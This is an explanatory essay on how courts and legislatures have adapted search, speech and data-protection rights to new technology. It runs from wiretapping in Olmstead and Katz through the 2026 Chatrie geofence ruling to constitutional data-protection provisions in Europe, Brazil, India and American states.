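In the 1920s Roy Olmstead ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle that took orders by telephone. Federal agents listened to the calls for months by tapping the lines in the basement of his office building and in the streets near his associates' houses. They had no warrant, and wiretapping was a crime in Washington state. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the agents had not searched anything, because they had not entered anyone's property, and had not seized anything, because they had only listened. Chief Justice William Howard Taft added that Congress could protect phone calls by statute.

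Justice Louis Brandeis dissented because he saw no difference between a sealed letter and a private telephone call. The government already needed a warrant to open a sealed letter, even one it was carrying in the post. He also expected more intrusive methods to follow, such as ways of reproducing papers in court without removing them from the owner's drawer.

Congress did legislate, though perhaps without thinking much about wiretaps. The Communications Act of 1934 included a clause forbidding anyone to "intercept any communication and divulge" its contents without the sender's permission. In 1937 the Supreme Court held that this applied to federal agents too, so prosecutors could not use wiretaps as evidence. The Justice Department then decided that the Act banned only intercepting and divulging together, so agents could keep tapping as long as the results stayed inside the government. In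 May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt told his attorney general to approve taps on suspected spies and subversives. Wiretapping therefore continued as an executive practice for almost three decades, even though the statute appeared to prohibit it.

The Court changed its mind in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Charles Katz, a gambler, phoned in bets from a public booth in Los Angeles, and FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of the booth without a warrant. The justices held by seven votes to one that this was a search, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Later courts have mostly used the test from Justice John Harlan's separate opinion. Under it, the police conduct a search if they intrude on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that society accepts as reasonable.

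Justice Hugo Black, the lone dissenter, pointed out that people in 1791 knew about eavesdroppers at windows and had not banned them in the Constitution. He did not think judges should rewrite the amendment to suit the times. His historical point is fair, but an eavesdropper in 1791 had to stand within earshot, where someone might catch him, while an agent with a wire could listen for months from a basement.

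Within six months of *Katz*, Congress passed a wiretap statute in the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968. It lets a judge approve a tap only for listed crimes, for up to 30 days at a time, and only if ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail. Agents must also try to avoid recording irrelevant calls. Much of this followed another 1967 judgment, *Berger v. New York*, which struck down a state eavesdropping law and explained its defects. The Court's reinterpretation established that the right existed, but ordinary legislation supplied nearly all the detail.

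### Lessig's translation

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig defends decisions like *Katz* as faithful to the Constitution, rather than as the judges' own preferences, by comparing a judge to a translator. A judge who applies an old rule in the old way after conditions have changed can get its meaning wrong, just as a word-for-word translation can get a sentence wrong.

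*Olmstead* is Lessig's main example. In 1791, a rule against entering houses and taking papers protected almost everything that people said and wrote in private, because the government could hardly get at it otherwise. By 1928, people conducted much of their private life over wires that ran outside their houses. Taft still required a physical entry, so the amendment protected much less than it once had. Brandeis wanted to apply the rule differently so that it would protect as much as before. Lessig thinks Brandeis was the more faithful reader, even though Taft looks more restrained.

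The method requires a judge to know what the old rule was for, and Lessig admits that there may be no answer. Suppose the FBI released a program that copied itself onto every computer in the country, looked for one stolen government document, and deleted itself wherever it found nothing. No innocent person would notice it. The program is harmless if the Fourth Amendment exists to spare people the disruption of a search, but outrageous if it exists to stop the government from looking through people's things without a reason. The drafters never had to choose between these purposes, because every search they knew of was disruptive, and Lessig concludes that today's judges must make that choice.

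### Kerr's equilibrium-adjustment

Judges can avoid that choice if they ask how much power the police had instead of what the rule was for. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argues that the Supreme Court has done this for generations, usually by intuition. He imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor the police have any tools. Officers can do little more than watch people in public, question witnesses, search houses and make arrests. Every later invention helps one side or the other, and Kerr compares judges who restore the balance to drivers trying to keep a constant speed through hilly country. Lessig's program would be an easy case under this approach because it would greatly increase police power.

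The theory works well on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a case that otherwise looks like a retreat from *Katz*. After a woman in Baltimore was robbed, a man began phoning her and saying he was the robber. Once he asked her to step onto her porch, and she saw the car from the robbery drive slowly past. Police traced a similar car to Michael Lee Smith and, without a warrant, asked the phone company to record the numbers dialled from his home. One of them was hers. The Court held by five to three that this was not a search, because Smith had voluntarily given the numbers to the phone company. It had ruled similarly on bank records three years earlier. Under what lawyers call the third-party doctrine, people who give information to a business take the risk that the business will pass it to the government.

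In Kerr's view, the telephone hid something the police could once see. Without a telephone, Smith would have had to visit the woman to threaten her. Officers could have watched him make the trip, but they could not have listened to a private conversation when he got there. If the police can get the number dialed without a warrant but need one for the conversation, they have about the same power they had before the telephone.

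But phone records cover everyone's calls, and no police force could ever have watched everyone's visits. Whether *Smith* preserved the old balance depends on whether one compares a dialed number with a single journey or with all of them. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that Kerr's theory is really originalism, with all of that method's problems, and that most of his examples do not strongly support it. One of those problems is choosing the baseline for comparison. Even so, the justices have increasingly reasoned this way, and Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes Kerr calling it "the Supreme Court's adopted methodology".

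### From car trackers to phone records

In *United States v. Jones*, the GPS case of 2012, the justices agreed unanimously on the result but gave different reasons. The majority relied on the old idea of trespass, since officers had physically attached the device to a car. Five justices, in two separate opinions, thought long-term tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy even without a trespass, partly because such tracking had once been too costly to do often.

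The Court had to choose when it considered phone records, because police can get them without touching anything. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had used a court order to get phone companies' records of which masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The order was issued under a 1986 statute and required less evidence than a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days or more of these records was a search. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine, reasoning that people cannot manage without a phone and do not really "share" their location with the phone company. It left open whether police could obtain a few hours' records without a warrant.

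The Supreme Court faced that question again in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 at gunpoint. Police could not identify him from witnesses or camera footage, but he had seemed to be talking on a mobile phone as he arrived. They obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to tell them whose phones had been inside a circle with a 150-metre radius around the building.

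Google could answer because of a service called Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. More than 500 million people had switched it on. The search had three stages:

- Google supplied locations without names for every phone inside the circle in the half-hour before and after the robbery. There were 19.
- Officers picked nine of these, and Google showed where each had been over two hours, including outside the circle.
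- Officers picked three of the nine, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie.

Google had received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. The judge thought the warrant was unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because American courts make an exception for officers who rely on a warrant in good faith. Chatrie then pleaded guilty while keeping the right to appeal, and was sentenced to 141 months in prison, according to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026). The full appeals court split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

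### The opinions in Chatrie

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six, including Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. Kagan argued that everything the Court had said about mast records in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Google's Location History. The mast records had placed Carpenter somewhere in an area of one-eighth to four square miles, about 101 times a day. Location History could place a phone within 20 metres, about 720 times a day, and estimate which floor of a building it was on. People also used Location History as a kind of diary, to look up a restaurant or see how far they had walked.

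The government's main argument was that two hours of movements reveal very little. Kagan replied that a single trip can be private, for example to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that the Court had never allowed a search merely because it was short. The recordings in *Katz* came to 18 minutes. The police could also choose which two hours to examine from a record of everyone's movements over years. The government's lawyer conceded that following someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that officers can't know in advance what they will find, so their conduct must count as a search from the start or not at all.

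The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on, which only about a third of account holders had done. Kagan noted that Google repeatedly asked people to turn it on and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. Nearly everything on a smartphone requires some consent, so the government's rule would also have left emails and photographs stored online unprotected.

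Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would abandon the *Katz* test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution's text. He asked whether the data were among Chatrie's "effects", a word that meant personal property in 1791. Google's terms called the records the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete them. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. A person can hand over property and still own it, as a driver does when giving car keys to a valet. AEI's *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie* defends Gorsuch's approach as proper originalism, because originalism preserves "the meanings of words" and not past practice.

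Gorsuch's approach has the advantage of starting from the amendment's own words. Its weakness is that much of the protection seems to depend on a company's terms of service and on state property law, both of which can change without anyone thinking about the Constitution.

Justice Samuel Alito replied that the police never received Chatrie's files, only a spreadsheet of facts taken from them, and that nobody owns the facts about where they were on a given afternoon. On privacy, he thought the Court should not extend *Carpenter* past the limit it had set, because Chatrie had volunteered the information, it covered two hours, and the circle was around a place open to the public. He also asked how the majority could distinguish location data from bank records, which reveal just as much about a person and which the police can still get without a warrant. Kagan's opinion doesn't really answer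 that. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with Alito that *Carpenter* did not cover this case, but she did not join his arguments about ownership or bank records. She also said she did not object to *Carpenter* itself. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part arguing that the Court should not have taken the case.

Alito objected there that the ruling would not change the outcome for Chatrie, and he therefore considered it an advisory opinion. Kerr's *The Slowing of Fourth Amendment Law, and Now Advisory Opinions* (2026) had made a similar point before the hearing, noting that only one of the fifteen appeals judges would have excluded the evidence and that the Supreme Court had declined to review that issue. Alito also thought the case not worth hearing because the technique was obsolete. In July 2025, almost a year before the judgment, Google had moved Location History from its own servers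 to people's phones, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer this kind of warrant. The majority left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor thought it plainly was not. In October 2026, Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported that argument on the remaining issues was going ahead.

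The judgment still matters for other companies. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose app collects customers' precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company keeps them. It is less clear whether police need a warrant to ask a search engine who has looked up a particular phrase. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that Colorado's highest court has required one and Pennsylvania's has not.

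*Chatrie* is also an awkward case for Kerr's theory, because it suggests that judges can agree to restore an old balance but disagree about what it was. Kagan relied on an idea close to Kerr's, preserving the privacy that existed in 1791, yet Kerr had filed a brief (2026) supporting the government. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the opinion surprising and said that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

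### Should judges or legislators go first?

Kerr's *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (2004) had argued that legislatures should usually take the lead. They can hear from everyone affected, write detailed rules before a technology is widespread, and revise them when it changes. A court has to wait for a suitable case, which may concern equipment already out of date. It learns about the technology from two opposing lawyers, and its ruling binds later judges. Kerr thought that statutes already protected Americans from electronic surveillance more than the Constitution did.

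Daniel Solove, Kerr's colleague at George Washington University, disagreed in a law review article, which he announced in a 2005 blog post, *The Fourth Amendment, New Technology, and Judicial Deference*. The article argued that Congress leaves gaps and rarely returns to fill them. The surveillance statutes are so complicated that judges struggle to follow them, and a court that finds a violation of the rules on stored email usually can't exclude the evidence. Judges also still have to understand the technology to apply the statutes to it.

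Both have evidence on their side. In support of Kerr, after the Court refused to protect dialled numbers in *Smith*, Congress in 1986 required the police to get a court order for them, although the police had to show very little to get one. But the same statute let the government obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. That may have seemed reasonable when storage was expensive and people downloaded their mail, but it made little sense once they kept years of it online. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of emails. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to add a warrant rule to the statute, but the Senate never passed the bill. The failure of such an obvious correction, even with unanimous support in the House, suggests that legislatures are less flexible in practice than Kerr's argument requires.

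Courts are slow too. Seven years passed between Chatrie's robbery and the ruling, and by then the technique had disappeared. Kerr's 2011 article argues for delay, because judges who rule before a technology has settled will often get it wrong. He considered rules with a time limit, but thought waiting was generally better.

While it waited, the limits came largely from Google. Lopez (2026) writes in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* that Google insisted on warrants when no court had required them. It also objected to 3,000 warrants that judges had already signed, and in 2,500 of those cases the police did not pursue the matter. According to Jackson, officers in Chatrie's case first wanted the second and third stages to cover all 19 phones, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. In 2025, Google changed its storage, which restored a practical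 limit that its own service had removed. However, Google was not elected to set these limits and could stop doing so.

Lopez doubts that judges will be as strict. They usually consider whether a search was reasonable after it has produced evidence against the accused, and the innocent people whose phones were also searched are not in court. Lopez therefore wants legislation, and points to Utah, which already generally requires a warrant for geofence data. A bill before the Senate would also limit the government's ability to buy data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Experience since 1928 suggests that judges and legislators have mostly taken turns setting the rules, and that Congress wrote its best surveillance law just after the Court had told it what was wrong.

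### Speech online

Courts extended free speech protection to the internet faster. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to anyone under eighteen, or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court struck down these provisions, except as they applied to obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Two justices would have upheld slightly more of the law.

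The government had relied on broadcasting cases. The Court answered that the internet had no scarce frequencies and no long history of licensing, and that people rarely came across indecent material there by accident. Anyone with a phone line could become a "town crier" with a worldwide audience. The justices saw no reason to protect online speech less than print, so they did not apply the weaker protection given to radio and television.

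The rest of the statute survived, including section 230, which stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Section 230 is ordinary law, so Congress could repeal it. It has probably done as much as *Reno* to shape what people can say online, since few companies would host millions of strangers' comments if they could be sued over each one.

The principle of *Reno* still stands, but the Court has become more willing to uphold regulation. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies remove or rank posts. A majority reasoned that choosing what goes into a feed is protected editorial activity, much like editing a newspaper, but the Court sent both cases back without a final ruling on the laws. In January 2025 it unanimously upheld a statute requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating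 it in the United States. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages.

The Texas case shows how much the 1997 result depended on the technology of the time. In *Reno*, the justices thought websites had no affordable way to check ages, so protecting children would in practice have kept material from adults. By 2025 the majority considered online age checks ordinary and applied a less demanding test. Justice Kagan, in dissent, would have kept the strictest test because the law still burdened adults' access to speech they had a right to see.

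### Tribe's amendment

In March 1991, at a conference on computers, freedom and privacy near San Francisco, the Harvard constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe proposed an amendment to settle in advance how existing rights apply to new technology. The amendment, which Congress never took up, would have applied the rights to speech, press, petition and assembly, and the protections against unreasonable searches and loss of liberty without due process, "without regard to the technological method or medium" that carries or stores information.

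The lack of such an amendment made little difference for speech, because the Court reached the same result six years later. In 1928, however, one would have mattered a great deal, because Taft could hardly have excluded telephone wires from a clause that expressly covered them. Americans might then have gained the protection of *Katz* 39 years earlier.

Tribe's wording would have helped much less with the search cases since 1991. Nobody in *Chatrie* denied that the Fourth Amendment applies to digital records. They disagreed about whether a person keeps any right in records that a company holds, which Tribe's wording does not address. His wording might have helped the government. Kagan and Roberts gave phone locations more protection than bank records because the technology is different, and because tracking by phone is much more thorough than following someone in the street. A judge told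 to ignore the technology could reasonably ask, as Gorsuch did, why an hour or two of digital tracking is a search when an officer could follow the same person for as long without a warrant.

Some American states have since added electronic data to the search clauses in their own constitutions. At the federal level, Strauss's argument that amendments seldom matter holds up well for online speech and fairly well for searches. The main drawbacks of relying on courts were delay and uncertainty.

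### Writing the internet into a constitution

Article 5A of the Greek constitution, added in 2001, gives everyone a right to take part in the "Information Society" and obliges the state to make it easier to get, produce and exchange information electronically. The obligation had little visible effect for some time. In 2008 only about three in ten Greek households had internet access, roughly half the European Union average. The article set no target or deadline, and courts can stop a government from acting much more easily than they can make it lay cables.

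In France, a much older text had a more immediate effect. In May 2009 the French parliament passed a law against illegal downloading that let a new administrative authority cut off a household's internet connection for up to a year. Opposition members referred it to the Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes. On 10 June the Council held that the "free communication of ideas and opinions", guaranteed by the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789, now includes the freedom to use online services because they have become so important to democratic life. Only a judge could therefore order a disconnection. The Council also objected that the law effectively made subscribers prove their innocence.

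The ruling did not create a right to a free or fast connection. Parliament responded the same autumn with a law that let judges impose the penalty, but they hardly ever did, and the government abolished the penalty in 2013. Still, the ruling took away a specific power within a month of the vote. The Declaration had become enforceable against parliament only in 1971, when the Council decided that a reference to it in the constitution's preamble was binding law. That reinterpretation allowed an eighteenth-century right to cover the internet in 2009.

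Germany amended its Basic Law in 2009 so that federal and state authorities could run computer systems together. In December 2007 the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled against job centres that federal and local authorities ran jointly, because citizens must be able to tell which level of government is responsible for a decision. Shared computing seemed open to the same objection. The new Article 91c allows federal and state authorities to plan, build and operate information systems jointly and to agree on common standards. A paragraph added in 2017 lets a federal law govern online access to the services of every level of government.

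The amendment settled a question about government powers that no interpretation of an individual right could have settled. The law itself followed within weeks and required authorities to offer their services online by the end of 2022. They missed the deadline for most services. The amendment had removed a legal obstacle, but thousands of offices still had to agree on software and replace paper procedures.

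Mexico went furthest, with a constitutional amendment in June 2013. By then, companies controlled by Carlos Slim had about 70 percent of the country's mobile phone lines and an even larger share of its landlines. When regulators acted against them, the companies went to court and often got the decisions suspended for years. The constitution provided for these suspensions, so an ordinary statute could not end them. The amendment ended them for decisions of a new regulator, the Federal Telecommunications Institute, which it made independent of the government. It also required the state to guarantee access to broadband and the internet, and required the institute to impose special rules on any company with more than half the market.

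This protection bound Congress as well as presidents. In 2014 Congress passed a law that stopped Slim's dominant mobile company from charging its rivals for connecting calls to its customers. Three years later the Supreme Court held that Congress had taken over a decision that belonged to the Institute. The judgment benefited Slim's company.

The Institute's independence lasted eleven years. A Mexican amendment needs two-thirds of the members present in each house of Congress and a majority of the state legislatures, and after the 2024 elections the governing party and its allies could meet both requirements. In December 2024 they amended the constitution again to abolish the Institute and six other autonomous bodies, which they called expensive and unnecessary. Opponents said the government was removing checks on itself. A July 2025 law set up a new telecommunications commission under the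 government's digital agency, and the right of access to the internet remains in the constitution.

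## How did data protection become a constitutional right?

Data protection means the rules on how governments and companies may collect, store, use and share information about people. It is broader than the protection against searches that American judges extended to phone records in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, because it also covers facts that people handed over openly, such as an address on a tax form. Several countries now treat it as a constitutional right. They took the steps in different orders:

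| Place | Statute | Leading court ruling | Constitutional text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1970 (Hesse), 1977 (federal) | 1983 | None in the Basic Law |
| Portugal | 1991 | 1989 | 1976 |
| European Union | 1995 | 2014 | 2000, binding since 2009 |
| Brazil | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
| India | 2023 | 2017 | None |

### Hesse's statute and the German census

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, as its authorities were moving their files onto shared computers. The law covered only public authorities in Hesse and created an independent commissioner to supervise them. The commissioner also had to watch whether computers were shifting power from parliament to the government, or from towns to the state, which most later laws did not address. Parliament gained a right to information from the state's computer centres. Sweden passed the first national law in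 May 1973 (poklaszlo, 2023, *The birth of informational self-determination*), and West Germany followed with a federal law in 1977.

These were all ordinary laws. According to Garnett's *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality*, a dispute over a census gave them a constitutional foundation. The Census Act of 1982 required everyone in West Germany to answer questions about their religion, work, income source, housing and journey to work, and anyone who refused could be fined. The federal parliament passed it unanimously, but by early 1983 thousands of people were calling for a boycott. In April the Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census, two weeks before it was due to start.

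In its final ruling, *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right that the Basic Law does not mention. The judges began with two of its articles, on human dignity and on the free development of one's personality. Earlier rulings had combined these into a general right of personality, which already implied that people may decide how much of their personal life to disclose.

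The judges then explained why computers made this matter more. Clerks once had to compile files by hand, but a computer can store facts indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine them with other records into a nearly complete profile, which the person concerned can neither check nor control. The judges expected people to behave differently if they could not tell who knew what about them. Someone who thinks the authorities will record attendance at a demonstration may stay at home, which harms both that person and a democracy that depends on people taking part. The judges concluded that everyone has a right to "informational self-determination", meaning the right to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of their own data.

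The judges' claim about behaviour was a prediction, and they cited no studies to support it. But the right doesn't depend entirely on that prediction, since a profile can be wrong or harmful even if nobody changes their behaviour because of it.

The right has limits, because information about a person also describes the society they live in, so nobody owns it outright. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, but only under a clear statute and only as far as the purpose requires. When officials collect data about named people, the statute must state precisely what the data are for, and officials may not store the data for purposes to be decided later. The judges also called for duties to inform people and delete data, and for independent data protection officers. They held that no data can be assumed to be trivial any longer, because an unimportant fact can become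 revealing once a computer links it to others.

A census cannot meet the rule about purposes because planners don't know in advance how they will use the figures, so the judges required other safeguards instead. Statisticians had to keep answers confidential, and they had to store names and addresses separately and delete them as soon as possible. The government had to tell people their rights in writing and could not assign census takers to the immediate neighbourhood where they lived.

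With these additions, the questions themselves were constitutional. But the judges struck down the clauses that let towns use the answers to correct their residents' registers and let statistical offices pass on individual records, without names, to ministries and local authorities. The Act forbade officials to use the register check against anyone, but the judges thought this was not enough because many other offices received data from the registers. The census went ahead in 1987 under a new statute.

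Beyond the census, the ruling meant that police forces and intelligence services needed clear statutes for the data they collected, and German legislatures spent much of the next decade writing them. In the early 1990s, a commission on constitutional reform considered adding data protection to the Basic Law, but the proposal fell short of a two-thirds majority. Hesse added the right to its constitution by referendum in 2018, 48 years after passing its data protection statute.

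A right that judges describe in general terms can adapt easily, even to practices those judges feared. As with nuclear safety in the Kalkar case, the 1983 judges left room for technical change by telling parliament to keep checking whether better statistical methods had made a full census unnecessary. At the time, they did not think that linking existing registers would intrude less than asking everybody. The 2011 census mainly used registers, with a survey of about a tenth of the population, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2018) held that it was compatible with informational self-determination. The 1983 judges had also warned that a uniform personal identifier could make full profiles possible, but a 2021 statute provides for the tax number to serve as a common identifier in dozens of public registers.

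### Portugal's punched cards

Portugal restricted the use of computers in its 1976 constitution, when it had no data protection statute. It had just emerged from almost fifty years of dictatorship, and the secret police had kept files on a great many citizens. Article 35, in three short paragraphs, gave people the right to find out what "mechanographic" records contained about them and to have mistakes corrected. It banned the use of computers to process information on a person's political convictions, religious faith or private life, except for statistics that identified no one. It also barred the state from giving citizens a single national number.

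Some of this soon became outdated. "Mechanographic" refers to punched-card machines, which were already becoming obsolete. The ban on processing information about private life suited a world in which only governments and large companies had computers, but read literally, it would have stopped a hospital from keeping patients' records on a computer.

Parliament revised the article in 1982, 1989 and 1997, which it could do by a two-thirds vote without a referendum. The 1982 revision restricted the linking of files and left the definition of personal data to a statute. In 1989 parliament replaced the punched-card wording with a reference to computerised files. In 1997, when Portugal had to implement a new European directive, parliament allowed the processing of sensitive data with the person's consent or under a statute with safeguards against discrimination. The 1997 revision also required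 an independent authority and gave paper files the same protection as computerised ones.

For its first fifteen years the article had little practical force because no statute defined its terms and no one had the power to enforce it. In 1989 the Constitutional Court declared that parliament was violating the constitution by failing to pass such a statute, and parliament passed one in 1991. Germany's constitution did not mention data in those years, but Germans were probably better protected because they had statutes, commissioners and a court willing to strike down laws.

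The ban on a single number has lasted best. It is still in force, which is why the identity card that Portugal introduced in 2007 carries separate numbers for civil identification, tax, social security and health. The ban did not depend on how any particular machine worked, but software can now match records by name and date of birth, so the ban still makes combining files harder, though no longer very hard.

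### From a market law to a charter

The European Union first legislated on data protection to help trade. National laws differed, and a country with strict rules could stop companies from sending data to one with lax rules. A 1995 directive therefore set common standards and required every member state to have an independent supervisory authority.

Five years later, the drafters of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights turned the directive's main principles into a separate right. Article 8 gives everyone the right to the protection of their personal data. Organisations must process data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or some other legitimate basis in law. People may see their data and have errors corrected, and an independent authority must check compliance. The Charter's official explanations list the directive as one of the sources of Article 8. Judges later used this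 right to test other legislation.

The Charter became binding in December 2009 and now ranks with the EU's founding treaties, which change only if every member state agrees. Its effect became clear in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). After terrorist attacks in Madrid and London, the EU had required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the rule.

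The EU's Court of Justice annulled the whole directive. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered practically the entire European population, including people with no link to any crime, and didn't require a court or independent body to approve access to the records. Like the German judges in 1983, the Court thought storing the records was likely to make people feel constantly watched.

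Governments kept trying to retain communications data, and the Court has since made exceptions. In 2020, for example, it allowed a country facing a serious threat to national security to order general retention for a limited time. The right still prevented the EU from requiring blanket retention everywhere, even though the European Parliament and the member states' governments had approved that requirement.

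The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, is based on a treaty article that repeats the right and gives the EU power to legislate on it. The GDPR has 99 articles and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Most of what people think of as European data protection is in this ordinary law, and the institutions that passed it can change it.

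### What the Digital Omnibus could loosen

In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to do that in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its most disputed change was to the definition of personal data. According to IAPP's *EDPB, EDPS detail concerns over personal data definition in joint opinion*, a new sentence would have specified that information about someone is not necessarily personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify that person. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to a software company. If the company has no realistic way to identify the patients, it might not have to follow the GDPR when using the records.

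The Commission meant the change to bring the text into line with a recent ruling of the Court of Justice, according to Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026). But in a joint statement (2026), the EDPB, the board of national data protection regulators, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, argued that the wording went beyond the ruling and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Commission had also asked for the power to issue detailed rules on when coded data stop being personal. According to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*, the regulators objected that this could in effect let the Commission redefine the scope of the law, and that applying the definition is the job of independent authorities under judicial control.

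In the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, the member states' governments dropped the new definition and kept the existing one (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). But the position would relax many other rules. It would let organisations use sensitive data, with safeguards, to develop and run AI systems. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that it would exempt some scientific research from certain duties, make it simpler to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests and reduce the number of cookie banners. Negotiations with the European Parliament have to wait until the Parliament agrees on its own position. A coalition of civil society groups, unions, academics and companies still thinks the package would seriously weaken fundamental rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition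 lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

An ordinary EU law could not abolish the independent authorities or people's right to see their data, because Article 8 of the Charter guarantees both. It could change deadlines, fines, exemptions for small risks and the precise conditions for training AI, as long as the Court considered the result proportionate.

Article 8 of the Charter protects "personal data" but doesn't define it, which makes the term difficult to settle. The regulators argue that the definition lies at the core of the Charter right, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. They have a point, because if legislators could define the term however they liked, they could empty the right without changing its text. The Court has read Article 8 as covering any information about an identified or identifiable person. But the meaning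 of "identifiable" is still open to dispute, and the Commission could say that the Court recently made it depend on who holds the data. The Charter also binds mainly public bodies, so Article 8 alone would constrain a company much less than the GDPR does.

### Brazil and India

Brazil passed a general data protection law in 2018 but postponed its start. In April 2020, during the pandemic, President Jair Bolsonaro issued a decree ordering phone companies to give the national statistics institute the name, number and address of every customer, so it could conduct household surveys by phone. The Supreme Court suspended the decree within days and confirmed the suspension by ten votes to one in May. The decree did not clearly define what the data were for, required far more data than a sample survey needs, and had few safeguards against leaks or misuse. The judges treated data protection as a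 fundamental right implied by the constitution's guarantees of dignity and privacy, and drew on the German census ruling.

Congress wrote the right into the constitution in February 2022 with Constitutional Amendment 115. Senators had proposed the amendment in 2019, before the ruling, and the Senate first approved it that July. It confirmed the Court's reading and made it harder to undo, since the Brazilian constitution forbids amendments that would abolish individual rights. It also gave the federal government exclusive power to legislate on data protection, where states and cities had begun to write their own rules. The judges could recognise a right by interpretation, but they could not so easily have taken lawmaking power from the states.

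In India, the right came only from judges. The government was enrolling more than a billion people in Aadhaar, an identity system based on fingerprints and iris scans, and argued in court that the constitution contained no right to privacy. Earlier rulings supported this argument, including one by eight judges in 1954. In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine judges unanimously overruled them on this point and held that privacy is part of the right to life and personal liberty. They held that privacy includes control over personal information and urged the government to create a data protection system.

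Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act six years later, and in November 2025 the government issued the rules needed to apply it. The Act lets the central government exempt any of its agencies on grounds such as security and public order. In 2018, the Supreme Court had upheld most of Aadhaar by four votes to one but barred private companies from relying on it under the original law.

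After Puttaswamy, the government had to justify its collection of data. But a court that recognises a right can't easily write the detailed rules that protect it, and in India the government that wanted the data also controlled the timetable for those rules. Germany's judges had an easier task in 1983 because the country already had data protection statutes and commissioners.

### Amendments in American states and Chile

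Voters in several American states have protected personal information by amending their state constitutions.

| State | Vote | In favour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | November 1972 | 63% | Adds privacy to the list of inalienable rights |
| Missouri | August 2014 | 75% | Adds electronic communications and data to the search clause |
| New Hampshire | November 2018 | 81% | Right to live free from government intrusion in private or personal information |
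| Michigan | November 2020 | 89% | Adds electronic data and communications to the search clause |
| Montana | November 2022 | 82% | Adds electronic data and communications to the search clause |

Courts have used California's amendment the most. Its sponsors warned voters about "government snooping" and computerised files, and judges have relied on those arguments to interpret it. In *White v. Davis* (1975), California's supreme court allowed a professor to sue over Los Angeles police officers who had posed as students and reported on class discussions. In a later case about drug tests for college athletes, the court held that the right also binds private organisations, but it upheld the tests.

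California voters later removed much of the right's force in criminal trials. Dinan's *State constitutional amendment processes and development of state declarations of rights* describes a 1982 amendment that stops judges from excluding relevant evidence unless federal law requires it or the legislature provides otherwise by a two-thirds vote. Prosecutors could therefore generally use evidence that police found by violating the state's privacy right. In 2015, 43 years after Californians gained that right, the legislature passed, by a two-thirds vote, a statute that requires warrants for most electronic data and lets judges exclude evidence gathered without one.

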